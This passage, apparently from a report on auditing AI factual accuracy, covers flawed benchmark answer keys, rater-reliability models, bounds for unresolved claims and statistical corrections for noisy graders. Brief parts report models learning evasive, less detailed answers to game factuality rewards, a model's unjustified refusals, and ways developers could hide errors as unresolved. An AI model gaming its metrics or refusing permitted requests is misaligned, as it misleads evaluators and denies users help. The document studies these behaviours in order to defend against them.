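Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists, so its answer key should be close to the best that experts can do. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, used its own agent and independent specialists to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

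One disputed question was about how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile setting. The answer key listed one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant American standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

The organisers of the exam responded with their own review. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated that experts disputed about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% in the whole public set. Their reviewers had to hear a rebuttal from the person who wrote the question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the 18% would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

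The organisers are right that one dissenter can be wrong. But a question's author has a reason to defend it, and some reviewers may defer to a confident specialist. The true rate of bad answers could be higher or lower than 18%, and even the lowest of these estimates is too high to treat the answer key as ground truth.

Two features of the exam made errors likely. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, which tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to one of these is marked wrong. If experts submit 10,000 questions, 5% of them with a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest, the filter keeps 1,900 sound questions and almost all 500 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to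 about 21%. Claims from ordinary chats don't pass through such a filter, so their labels should be more accurate. However, an auditor creates a similar filter by sending experts only the claims on which a grader and an assistant disagree.

Later checks found errors in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one about metal fatigue didn't specify how many load cycles to assume. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard.

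*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. It kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, noting the expertise each would need. The revisions also covered wording, notation and worked solutions, and the team put many questions outside the sciences straight into the uncertain group, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average across the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been faulty.

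Reference answers to simple factual questions also need correcting. *SimpleQA Verified* corrected or dropped questions whose reference answers were wrong or whose sources conflicted. The final set has 1,000 questions, though much of the cut came from removing duplicates and balancing topics.

Errors in individual labels can also cancel out in the total, which makes them hard to notice. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* covers 96 chatbot answers about a childhood disease of the blood vessels. When the researchers rescored the answers for missing clinical information, they removed the omission label from 12 answers and added it to 15 others. The total rose only from 13 to 16, but just one answer had the label both times. A developer who tested a grader against the first set of labels would have marked it wrong for flagging 15 of the 16 answers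 that had omissions.

### Double labelling and adjudication

The simplest protection is to have two experts label each claim without seeing each other's verdict. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of claims and both be wrong on 1%. Having a third expert, who is right 90% of the time, rule on those 18% brings the overall error rate down to 2.8%.

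The ruling should rest on evidence rather than seniority. A workable procedure looks like this:

1. Each expert records a verdict, the passage that supports it, and a level of confidence.
2. Where the verdicts differ, a third expert reads both sets of evidence without knowing whose they are.
3. Each of the first two may answer the other's evidence once.
4. The third expert decides, or labels the claim unresolved if the evidence doesn't settle it.

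Zhai and colleagues used a version of this method. Two teams independently proposed repairs to each faulty question, and another group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them.

Rechecking labels against the evidence can change many of them. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) built an answer key for classroom polls from the lecture transcripts. It then rechecked the transcript for 90 questions on which most students had disagreed with the key, and corrected the key for 28. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did a similar check on statistics exam questions that no model, or only one, had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys.

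Both checks covered only cases where somebody had disagreed, so they would have missed mistakes that everyone agreed on, as would the review of SAFE's disagreements. An auditor should therefore also have a random sample of agreed labels reviewed again.

### The Dawid and Skene model

When several people have labelled each claim, a majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a pharmacist. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability and weights the votes accordingly, without needing the right answers.

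Suppose three people label an invented claim, "Adding tramadol to sertraline doubles the risk of serotonin syndrome." The pharmacist labels it false and two general annotators label it true. Assume for now that the auditor knows how reliable each person is, and that 90% of claims in the sample are true.

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Label | Chance of this label if the claim is true | Chance of this label if it is false |
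|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 98% | 95% | False | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Annotator 1 | 95% | 30% | True | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Annotator 2 | 95% | 30% | True | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The model multiplies the starting probability by the chance of each label:

True: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0162

False: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0466

The probability that the claim is false is 0.0466 / (0.0162 + 0.0466), or 74%, so the pharmacist's label outweighs the majority's. The annotators' approval is weak evidence because they approve most false claims. If each annotator had a specificity of 80%, the same three labels would give a probability of only 19%.

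In practice nobody knows these rates at the start. The method finds them by going round in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's labels with it to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the share of claims that are true.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, as above.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the figures no longer change.

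If the same people label every claim, the method needs at least three raters. With three, it must estimate seven unknowns: the share of claims that are true, and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Three raters can produce eight combinations of labels, and because the shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, they provide seven independent numbers. Two raters provide three numbers for five unknowns, so many different estimates would fit equally well. The method must also assume that raters are right more often than chance, since otherwise it could swap "true" and "false" throughout.

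The model would probably do little for HealthBench. It helps most when some raters are consistently worse than others, but differences in leniency between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual doctors, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Equally lenient doctors can still differ in accuracy, which these figures don't measure. Supplying the missing facts about the patient looks more promising than reweighting the doctors' votes.

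### When raters share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that, once the truth of a claim is fixed, one rater's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Suppose the two annotators rely on the same outdated review article and always give the same label. The model then fits the data perfectly with both annotators' error rates set to zero and every disagreement counted as the pharmacist's mistake. Labeling more claims won't help, because the two annotators will still always agree. With only three raters, fitting the model also uses all the information in the labels, leaving none to test the assumption.

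Raters can make the same error without copying a source. Doctors who trained on the same guideline can share its errors, and a subtle claim can mislead every rater. AI graders are a particular concern. Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper and found that 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched in substance, against 3% of pairs from two humans. They measured overlap in the points reviewers raised, not in their mistakes, but it would still be unwise to count three AI graders as three independent votes.

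An auditor can choose raters who trained in different places and have them search separately. Planted claims, like those in the DeepFact study, also help. If raters clearly depend on the same source, the auditor should count them as one rater.

### When the AI knows more than the labeller

If an assistant is right about an obscure interaction that the expert hasn't heard of, the reference label will wrongly mark the answer as an error. Such cases make up a growing share of apparent errors as assistants improve, because assistants make fewer mistakes but experts don't.

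In the peer-review study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists who examined those criticisms judged 82% of them correct. An auditor who had used the human reviews as an answer key would therefore have marked about a fifth of the AI's criticisms wrong even though specialists accepted them. Believing the AI whenever it disagrees with an expert wouldn't solve the problem either, because between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

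People can often check an argument that they could not have produced. A GP may not know how two drugs interact but can read the passage in a regulator's document that describes the interaction. Experts can therefore label more claims if the assistant or the grader provides its evidence for them to judge. However, the cited passage may be real and relevant while contrary evidence is left out. A second model instructed to find the best evidence against the claim reduces this risk, provided the two models don't tend to miss the same evidence.

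Labellers can check some claims by machine, without being experts themselves. They can run a piece of code to see whether it returns 12, as a reply says, or use a calculator to confirm that eight 50 mg tablets contain 400 mg. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so labellers can rely on a proof even if no human could have found it.

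Running code and checking proofs by machine still leave some judgments to people. Running a function can refute the claim that it sorts any list but can't establish it, because a function that passes ten tests can fail the eleventh. A proof checker confirms a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the sentence in the reply. No equivalent check exists for most of what patients, tenants or taxpayers ask. A trial might one day measure how much tramadol adds to the risk from sertraline, but an auditor can't run a trial for every claim. Error rates for code and mathematics will therefore be based on more reliable labels than those for medicine or law, and an average across all these fields hides the difference.

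### Whether AI help improves the labels

Experts increasingly label with AI at their side. FutureHouse used its own agent to audit the exam, and Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question before their experts ruled on it. The models' later gains of 30 to 40 points on faulty questions could mean that the models had been right all along. They could also mean that the experts drifted towards the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues told their experts to treat model output only as supporting evidence, but the scores alone can't separate the two explanations. (Most of the team works on Alibaba's own models or elsewhere in the company.)

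Specialists would probably benefit from AI help. In the DeepFact study, either the specialist or the AI agent, but not both, was right on 44% of the planted claims, so each could have corrected many of the other's mistakes. But it is unclear whether specialists would accept the AI's help only when it is right.

Showing experts the grader's verdicts can make their labels more accurate but less useful for evaluating the grader. Suppose a sample contains 100 false claims, of which the grader catches 80. Experts working alone catch 75, and their misses are independent of the grader's. The grader caught 60 of those 75, which gives the correct specificity of 80%. Experts who see the grader's verdicts first catch 85, including all 80 that the grader caught. Measured against these labels, the grader appears to have a specificity of 94%, because the experts also missed 15 of the 20 false claims it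 missed.

A direct test would randomly assign claims to experts with or without AI help and plant some claims on which the AI is confidently wrong. If assisted experts do better where the AI is right and no worse where it is wrong, the help makes them more accurate. Worse results on the planted claims would mean that part of the extra agreement is deference to the AI. Until such a test is run, experts can record a verdict before they see the AI's evidence and revise it afterward, and the auditor can keep both versions. The first verdicts are better for testing the grader, and the revised ones are a better guide to whether the claims are true.

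## How to count claims that nobody could settle

Private doses, old prices, contested judgements and gaps in specialist knowledge all leave an auditor with claims that have no verdict, and the error rate depends on how the auditor counts them. An unresolved claim is a factual claim that reached the grader, but that neither the grader nor any human reviewer could label true or false. Claim (c), about the risk at the user's 50 mg dose, is an example. Unresolved claims need a separate count from three other things:

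- False claims, which the evidence contradicts. A reply sent today that puts the prescription charge at £9.65 is false.
- Statements that the extractor filtered out. Most extractors would drop (e), about doctors prescribing opioids too readily, as an opinion, so the grader would never see it.
- Declined answers. An assistant that writes "I can't judge the risk without knowing your dose" has made no claim about how large the risk is.

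A grader can fail to settle a claim for different reasons. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, allows "not enough evidence" both when the search results can't verify part of a claim and when they support and contradict the same part. More searching may find a missing fact, but if sources conflict, somebody has to judge which to believe.

Whether a claim is unresolved also depends on how it is checked. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked claims from AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. Passages from the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that a web search had supported.

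The line between unresolved claims and statements that should be filtered out is also blurred. Two people who reviewed 300 extracted claims for the same study agreed that 24 of them were not claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* excluded a statement as "unevaluable" only if all three annotators chose that label. If two chose it and the third chose "not enough information", the statement was counted as unresolved.

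Accuracy alone can hide a large difference between models that decline questions at different rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. An older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The two were almost equally accurate, but the older model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. However, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found no valid reason for a quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals. In one case, the model mistook a request for studies on vaccine intervals for a request for medical advice.

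### From 80% to 96%

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims and labels 800 true, 40 false and 160 unresolved. If the auditor drops the unresolved claims, accuracy is 800 out of 840, or 95.2%. Accuracy across all 1,000 claims is 80% if the unresolved claims are all false and 96% if they are all true. Without any assumption about the unresolved claims, the auditor can say only that accuracy is within that range.

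This is worst-case bounding for missing data, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces to his own work in 1989. Applied to claims, it starts from an identity:

P(true) = P(true | settled) × P(settled) + P(true | unresolved) × P(unresolved)

Here P(true | settled) is the share of settled claims that are true, which is 95.2%, and P(settled) is 84%. The only unknown is P(true | unresolved), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

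T / N ≤ accuracy ≤ (T + U) / N

where T is the number of claims labelled true, U the number unresolved and N the total. The width of the range is U / N, the unresolved share, which is 16 percentage points in the example. (The formula takes the settled labels as correct. Mistakes among them are a separate problem.)

A larger sample doesn't narrow this range. If the auditor checks 100,000 claims and the shares stay the same, 16,000 are unresolved and the limits are still 80% and 96%. The larger sample reduces only the random error in each limit, which for the lower one falls from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.25. According to Manski, problems of this kind require better data rather than more data.

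Real data can give even wider ranges. The Japanese annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* found 929 claims supported and 250 refuted, and could not settle 559. The paper reports that roughly one in five verifiable claims was incorrect (250 out of 1,179). If the unsettled claims are included, the error rate could be anywhere from 14%, if all of them were correct, to 47%, if all were incorrect.

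OpenAI's rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking may hide a similar range. If its grader couldn't settle 10% of all claims and OpenAI dropped those, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

The range tends to be wider still for whole replies. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 125 replies. Thirty of these contain a claim found to be false, and another 60 contain no such claim but at least one unresolved one. The share of replies with a false claim is then between 24% and 72%.

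An old objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 he had concluded that its numbers were too large to help. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reports what the data can't show, and that researchers who insist on a single number give in to "the lure of incredible certitude". His argument seems right for a certificate. If more than 2% of claims are unresolved, nobody can certify that fewer than 2% are false without assuming something about the unresolved ones, and readers should know what that assumption is.

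### The treatments in use

Each common treatment of unresolved claims gives a different result for the same 1,000 claims:

| Treatment | Accuracy | Assumption about the 160 unresolved claims |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95.2% | About 152 are true, the same share as among settled claims |
| Estimate them from similar settled claims | 94.7% | Within each topic, they are as accurate as settled claims |
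| Give half credit | 88.0% | Half are true |
| Count them as errors | 80.0% | All are false |
| Report a third category | 80% true, 4% false, 16% unresolved | None |

Published metrics count undecidable claims differently. Fan and colleagues divide the number of failed claims in HalluHard by the number that are "extracted and verifiable", which excludes the rest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count an undecidable statement as half an error in their hallucination score and as a full error in their factual precision. *Nomad* (2026), which scores AI-written reports, gives a supported claim one point and a claim whose cited source can't be retrieved a quarter of a point.

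*LLMPEDIA* reports results both with and without unverifiable claims. In a random sample of its AI-written encyclopedia articles, 68.4% of claims about subjects that Wikipedia covers were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. The paper also reports a precision of 97.1%, which leaves out the unverifiable claims, so a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that they made up almost a third of the total.

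The 94.7% in the table comes from an invented breakdown by topic. Suppose 200 of the settled claims concern health and 20 of them are false, while 20 of the other 640 are false. If 120 of the unresolved claims concern health, the auditor would expect 10% of them, or 12, to be false. About 3% of the other 40 unresolved claims, or roughly one, would also be false. Adding these to the 40 false settled claims gives 53 false claims out of 1,000. The estimate accounts for health claims being harder to settle, but it still assumes that unsettled health claims are as accurate as settled ones.

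### Why unresolved claims differ from settled ones

That assumption is doubtful because whether a claim is true affects how easy it is to settle. A real law usually has a web page, but few pages document that an invented law doesn't exist. A grader that requires positive evidence before it answers "false" will therefore leave many false claims unresolved. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims are true and 100 are false, and the grader settles 800 of the true ones but only 40 of the false ones. The labels would be the same as in the example. The actual accuracy would be 90%, but dropping the unresolved claims would give 95.2%.

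Obscure subjects add to the problem because sources are scarce, which affects the assistant's answers and often leaves the grader with little evidence to check them. Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items but guess about the little-known ones, possibly because they had seen just enough text to attempt an answer.

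The most direct evidence comes from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, who had two people check 570 statements that their grader had labelled undecidable. The two people found 57% factual and 43% not, though the 43% may include some statements that they couldn't settle either. Statements the grader could settle were clearly more accurate, since it had labelled 69% to 92% of all the same models' statements supported, depending on the model and the difficulty of the prompts, even when the total included undecidable ones. If 57% of the 160 unresolved claims in the example were true, accuracy would be 89% and the error rate 11%, more than double the 4.8% that comes from dropping them.

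Giving undecidable statements half credit is also unfair to some developers. It understated GPT-4o's accuracy much more than Llama 3.1 405B's, because 68% of GPT-4o's undecidable statements were factual, compared with 51% of Llama's.

VeriScore in effect counts every unresolved claim as an error, which is too harsh. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked VeriScore's verdicts against human judgments. On claims where both annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support.

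An auditor might therefore make the weaker assumption that unresolved claims are no more accurate than settled ones. The range then becomes 80% to 95.2%, and dropping the unresolved claims gives the top of that range.

### How a developer could exploit the rules

If unresolved claims don't count, a developer gains when more of its errors are classed as unresolved. Suppose it persuades the auditor that 20 of the 40 false claims are too ambiguous to judge. Accuracy among settled claims rises from 95.2% to 97.6%, although the replies haven't changed. The worst case, which treats every unresolved claim as false, stays at 80%, so publishing a range would limit the benefit.

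Even a range would not reveal the unresolved claims if they were excluded at the extraction step. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces a FactBench prompt that instructs a model to call a claim "not verifiable" if its references are ambiguous. The instruction is reasonable, but if a developer stretched it to cover all 160 unresolved claims, none of them would reach the grader. The report would then show 840 claims, none unresolved, and an accuracy of 95.2% with no range.

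A developer could also train its model to be vaguer. "At a typical dose, the risk is usually modest" is harder to refute than a statement about the risk at 50 mg. Whether such wording improves the score depends on how undecidable statements are counted. FactBench's precision score penalises them, so Llama 3.1 405B scored lower for calling a guide to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation". Under a rule that drops undecidable statements, that phrase would not have affected its score.

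Some vague statements are easy to settle because they are almost certain to be true, such as "tramadol has been on sale for decades". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) trains models to be less specific when they are less confident, and reports a clear trade-off between factuality and specificity. Being less specific can be honest, since a model that is unsure of the year should say "in the 1970s". But it also raises the accuracy rate by telling the user less, and worst-case bounds don't reveal this because no claims are left unresolved.

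Training can produce this behavior by accident. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models rewarded only for the share of correct claims learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same "evasive strategy". Chen and colleagues added rewards for detail and relevance, and reported 23% more correct facts per answer and fewer errors. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the method with a tenth of the training, the number of correct facts fell.

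That study also shows how much the scoring of replies without claims can affect precision. A model trained with a method called FAITH averaged only 0.1 claims per reply on one set of general questions. Its precision was 10% if replies with no claims scored zero, and 78% if they were excluded.

### Safeguards

Before anyone sees a verdict, the auditor should set rules for which statements the extractor may discard, how long the grader searches before it gives up, what evidence it needs to label a claim false, and how unresolved claims count in the main accuracy figure. The published results should then give the number of statements discarded at extraction, the numbers of claims labelled true, false and unresolved, the share of requests declined, and the average number of correct claims per reply. That average would probably fall if the model became vaguer or more evasive.

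Recording why each claim is unresolved can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection, unrelated to a person's HIV status. Treating those cases as a random sample narrowed the range. Suppose 40 of the 160 claims are unresolved because the grader's software crashed at random. The auditor can set them aside, which leaves 960 claims and a range of 83.3% to 95.8%. Claims left unresolved because a page failed to load are less safe to set aside, because the assistant may have invented the link.

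*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends showing how much each added assumption shrinks the range. A certificate could report 80% to 96% with no assumptions, then 83.3% to 95.8% assuming the crashes were random. A reader who doubts an assumption can use the wider range.

The most useful safeguard is to check some of the unresolved claims more thoroughly, for example by asking consenting users or consulting specialists. Suppose the auditor settles 80 of the 160 and finds 60 true and 20 false. There are now 860 true claims, 60 false and 80 unresolved, so accuracy is between 86% and 94%. Settling those 80 claims halves the range from 16 points to 8, whatever the verdicts.

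If the auditor chose the 80 claims at random, the other 80 should resemble them. The best estimate is then that 120 of the original 160 are true, which puts accuracy for these 1,000 claims at 92%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 93%. Picking the 80 easiest claims would give the same eight-point range but no basis for this estimate. Random selection also gives a developer less reason to push false claims into the unresolved category, since the deeper check would find many of them.

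Checking 80 claims would cost $600 at the $7.50 per claim that the Japanese study paid, though harder claims would probably cost more. Some would stay unresolved, such as a claim about a patient's dose when the patient never replies. If the auditor drew 80 claims at random and could settle only 60, finding 45 true and 15 false, between 56% and 81% of the sample would be true, depending on how many of the other 20 were true. Applying that range to all 160 gives an overall accuracy of 89% to 93%, before accounting for sampling error.

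## How far labelling errors limit a certified accuracy rate

A settled claim can still have the wrong label. The example grader from the first section labels 95% of true claims true (its sensitivity) and 80% of false claims false (its specificity), so the share of claims it labels true isn't the assistant's real accuracy. An auditor can estimate the real accuracy from that share, but only as precisely as the grader's error rates have been measured.

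### From the reported rate to the true one

Let t be the assistant's true accuracy, p the share of claims that the grader labels true, q1 the grader's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The grader labels two groups of claims true: the true ones it recognises, which are q1 × t of the total, and the false ones it misses, which are (1 − q0) × (1 − t). Adding them gives

p = q1 × t + (1 − q0) × (1 − t)

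For an assistant that is 97% accurate, p = 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 92.75%, so the grader reports an error rate of 7.25% when the real one is 3%. The grader misses a fifth of the false claims, which raises the measured accuracy, but it also rejects a twentieth of the true claims, which lowers it much more because true claims outnumber false ones by 32 to 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows where the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For this grader, that happens at a true accuracy of 80%. The grader underestimates accuracy above that point and overestimates it below.

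Solving the equation for t gives

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce false alarms and misses. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Here it is 0.75, and (0.9275 − 0.20) / 0.75 recovers the 97%.

In practice the auditor has only estimates of q1 and q0, and a small mistake in q1 does a lot of damage:

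| Sensitivity used in the correction | Corrected accuracy | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 95% (the real value) | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

If the assumed sensitivity is wrong by two points, the estimated error rate can be almost zero or nearly double its real value, depending on the direction of the mistake. Specificity matters much less because only 3% of the claims are false. Assuming a specificity of 70% or 90% instead of the real 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 96.5% or 97.4%.

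### Why more traffic does not help

To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within two points, with 95% confidence, people have to label about

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

true claims. A random sample of 470 claims would contain about that many, and would cost roughly $3,500 at the Japanese study's price of $7.50 each. It would also contain only about 14 false claims, so the auditor would have to find more of those elsewhere to measure specificity. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the work, and for this grader it comes to about one false claim for every six true ones.

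Their formula for the variance of the corrected accuracy shows what each kind of data contributes:

[ p(1 − p)/n + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 ] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

Here n is the number of claims that only the grader has labelled, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of true and false claims that people have also labelled. With 456 true and 100 false claims in the calibration sample, grading 10,000 claims gives a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. Grading a million narrows it only to ±2.6 points, because the extra claims shrink just the first term, which was already small.

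Correcting the raw rate is still far better than using it as is. Lee and colleagues simulated a weaker grader with 1,000 graded items and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. They then tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The corrected intervals again contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to certify an error rate of 2%.

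Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat certification directly as a statistical test. The starting assumption is that the error rate is at or above the limit, and the auditor issues a certificate only if the data make that implausible. For a limit of 5%, the steps with the example grader are:

1. Convert the limit into a share of flagged claims. An assistant with exactly 5% errors would have 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 8.75% of its claims flagged.
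2. Subtract a margin for chance, including chance in the estimates of q1 and q0. With 10,000 graded claims and the same calibration sample, the margin is 1.7 points, so the threshold is about 7.1%.
3. Certify the assistant if the grader flags less than that.

The assistant with a real error rate of 3% has about 7.25% of its claims flagged, so it would fail slightly more often than it passed, even though it is well within the limit. If the auditor knew q1 and q0 exactly, the margin would be only 0.5 points and the assistant would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and every practical method they tested had this gap.

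### What 75% agreement allows

OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of the grader it used on ChatGPT traffic, only that people agreed with it on 75% of claims. If both the grader and the people label every claim true or false, their error rates can differ by at most the share of claims they disagree about, here 25 percentage points, because claims they label the same way count equally toward both rates. If the grader called 4.5% of the checked claims false, the people could have called up to 29.5% false.

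The real gap between the two error rates may be far smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. If only the grader marked 12.5% of the claims as incorrect, and only the people marked another 12.5% as incorrect, the two error rates would be identical.

That much cancellation is possible only if the grader labelled at least 12.5% of the sample false. In a random sample where it labelled 4.5% false, it would have too few "false" labels to offset the people's, so the people must have labelled at least 20.5% false. A small gap between the two rates would therefore imply that OpenAI's sample held more doubtful claims than the traffic of its best model, or that many of the disagreements involved the label "unsure". Where the grader and the people differed, OpenAI judged the grader right more often, so the people's rate may be the less accurate one. These comparisons don't limit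 how far both rates are from the truth, because the grader and the people can make the same mistakes.

### Starting from the human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts with the grader's rate and adjusts it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the rate that people found in a random sample, and uses the grader only to check whether that sample was typical:

estimate = h + λ × (g_all − g_sample)

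Here h is the share of sampled claims that people labelled true, g_sample is the share of the same claims that the grader labelled true, and g_all is the share it labelled true across all traffic. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. Plain PPI uses a weight of 1, and a refinement called PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.32 for the example grader when traffic is plentiful.

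Suppose people label 2,000 claims and find 97.4% true. The grader labels 93.75% of the same claims true but only 92.75% of all claims, which suggests the sample was a little easier than average. With λ = 0.32, PPI++ lowers the estimate to 97.4 − 0.32 × 1 ≈ 97.1%. The auditor doesn't need to know q1 or q0. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the grader is.

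*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies these formulas to the example grader, assuming unlimited traffic. It gives, for each method, the number of randomly chosen claims that people must label to estimate an accuracy of 97% to within half a percentage point.

| Method | Claims that people must label |
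|---|---|
| People only, ignoring the grader | about 4,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 13,900 |
| Plain PPI | about 8,100 |
| PPI++ | about 3,400 |

With this grader, two of the three corrections give worse estimates than using human labels alone, and the best one reduces the number of human labels needed by only a quarter. The grader judges 94.5% of claims correctly, but two-thirds of the claims it flags are true, so a flag is weak evidence that a claim is false. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the Rogan–Gladen correction would beat human labels alone for an assistant this accurate only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both above about 97.3%.

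The methods rank in the same order on real data. Chen, Lu and colleagues took human votes on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, revealed a random tenth of the votes (between 40 and 50 per pair), and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and contained the true value about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but at 76 to 96 points they were too wide to be much use. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the Rogan–Gladen method divides by J, which magnifies every error when J is small. Voters' preferences are also harder to predict than facts, so a fact-checking grader should do better.

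PPI++ works less well in small samples, because the auditor must estimate λ from the same few human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that it beats human labels alone only if the grader's labels correlate strongly enough with the people's. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.1 with 100 human labels. The example grader's correlation, 0.49, is well above that minimum. But true-or-false labels don't follow a bell curve, and 100 claims would include only about three false ones, so an auditor shouldn't rely on that margin. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels are needed, and warns that people who plan as if the grader's labels were correct will collect too few.

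Another approach, maximum likelihood, finds the values of t, q1 and q0 that make all the observed human and grader labels most probable. For true-or-false labels, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) add constraints in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use the human labels to work out a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then allow only solutions within those ranges. This stops the method from settling on implausible error rates when human labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the constraints cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. Estimating separate error rates for claims on which the grader was more or less confident cut it by up to about 30%.

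A wrong assumption about the grader's error rates can bias the estimate. If the auditor fixes the grader's sensitivity at 96% when it is really 95%, and grader labels vastly outnumber human ones, the estimate settles near 95.7% instead of 97%, and more data won't correct it. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by using ranges rather than fixed values, but their default ranges are 75% intervals, which can easily miss the real value. They also show that when errors are rare, it is most important to get the rate of false alarms on correct answers right, for the reason shown in the first table.

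### Reusing one calibration sample

PPI++ needs human labels from the same population whose accuracy it estimates. If a developer replaces a 97% accurate model with one that is 94% accurate, and the auditor keeps the old human labels, PPI++ gives an estimate of about 96.3%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 94%, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues consider this the main argument for Rogan–Gladen, the older method. It also suggests that an auditor could save work by calibrating the grader once and using the result for every model.

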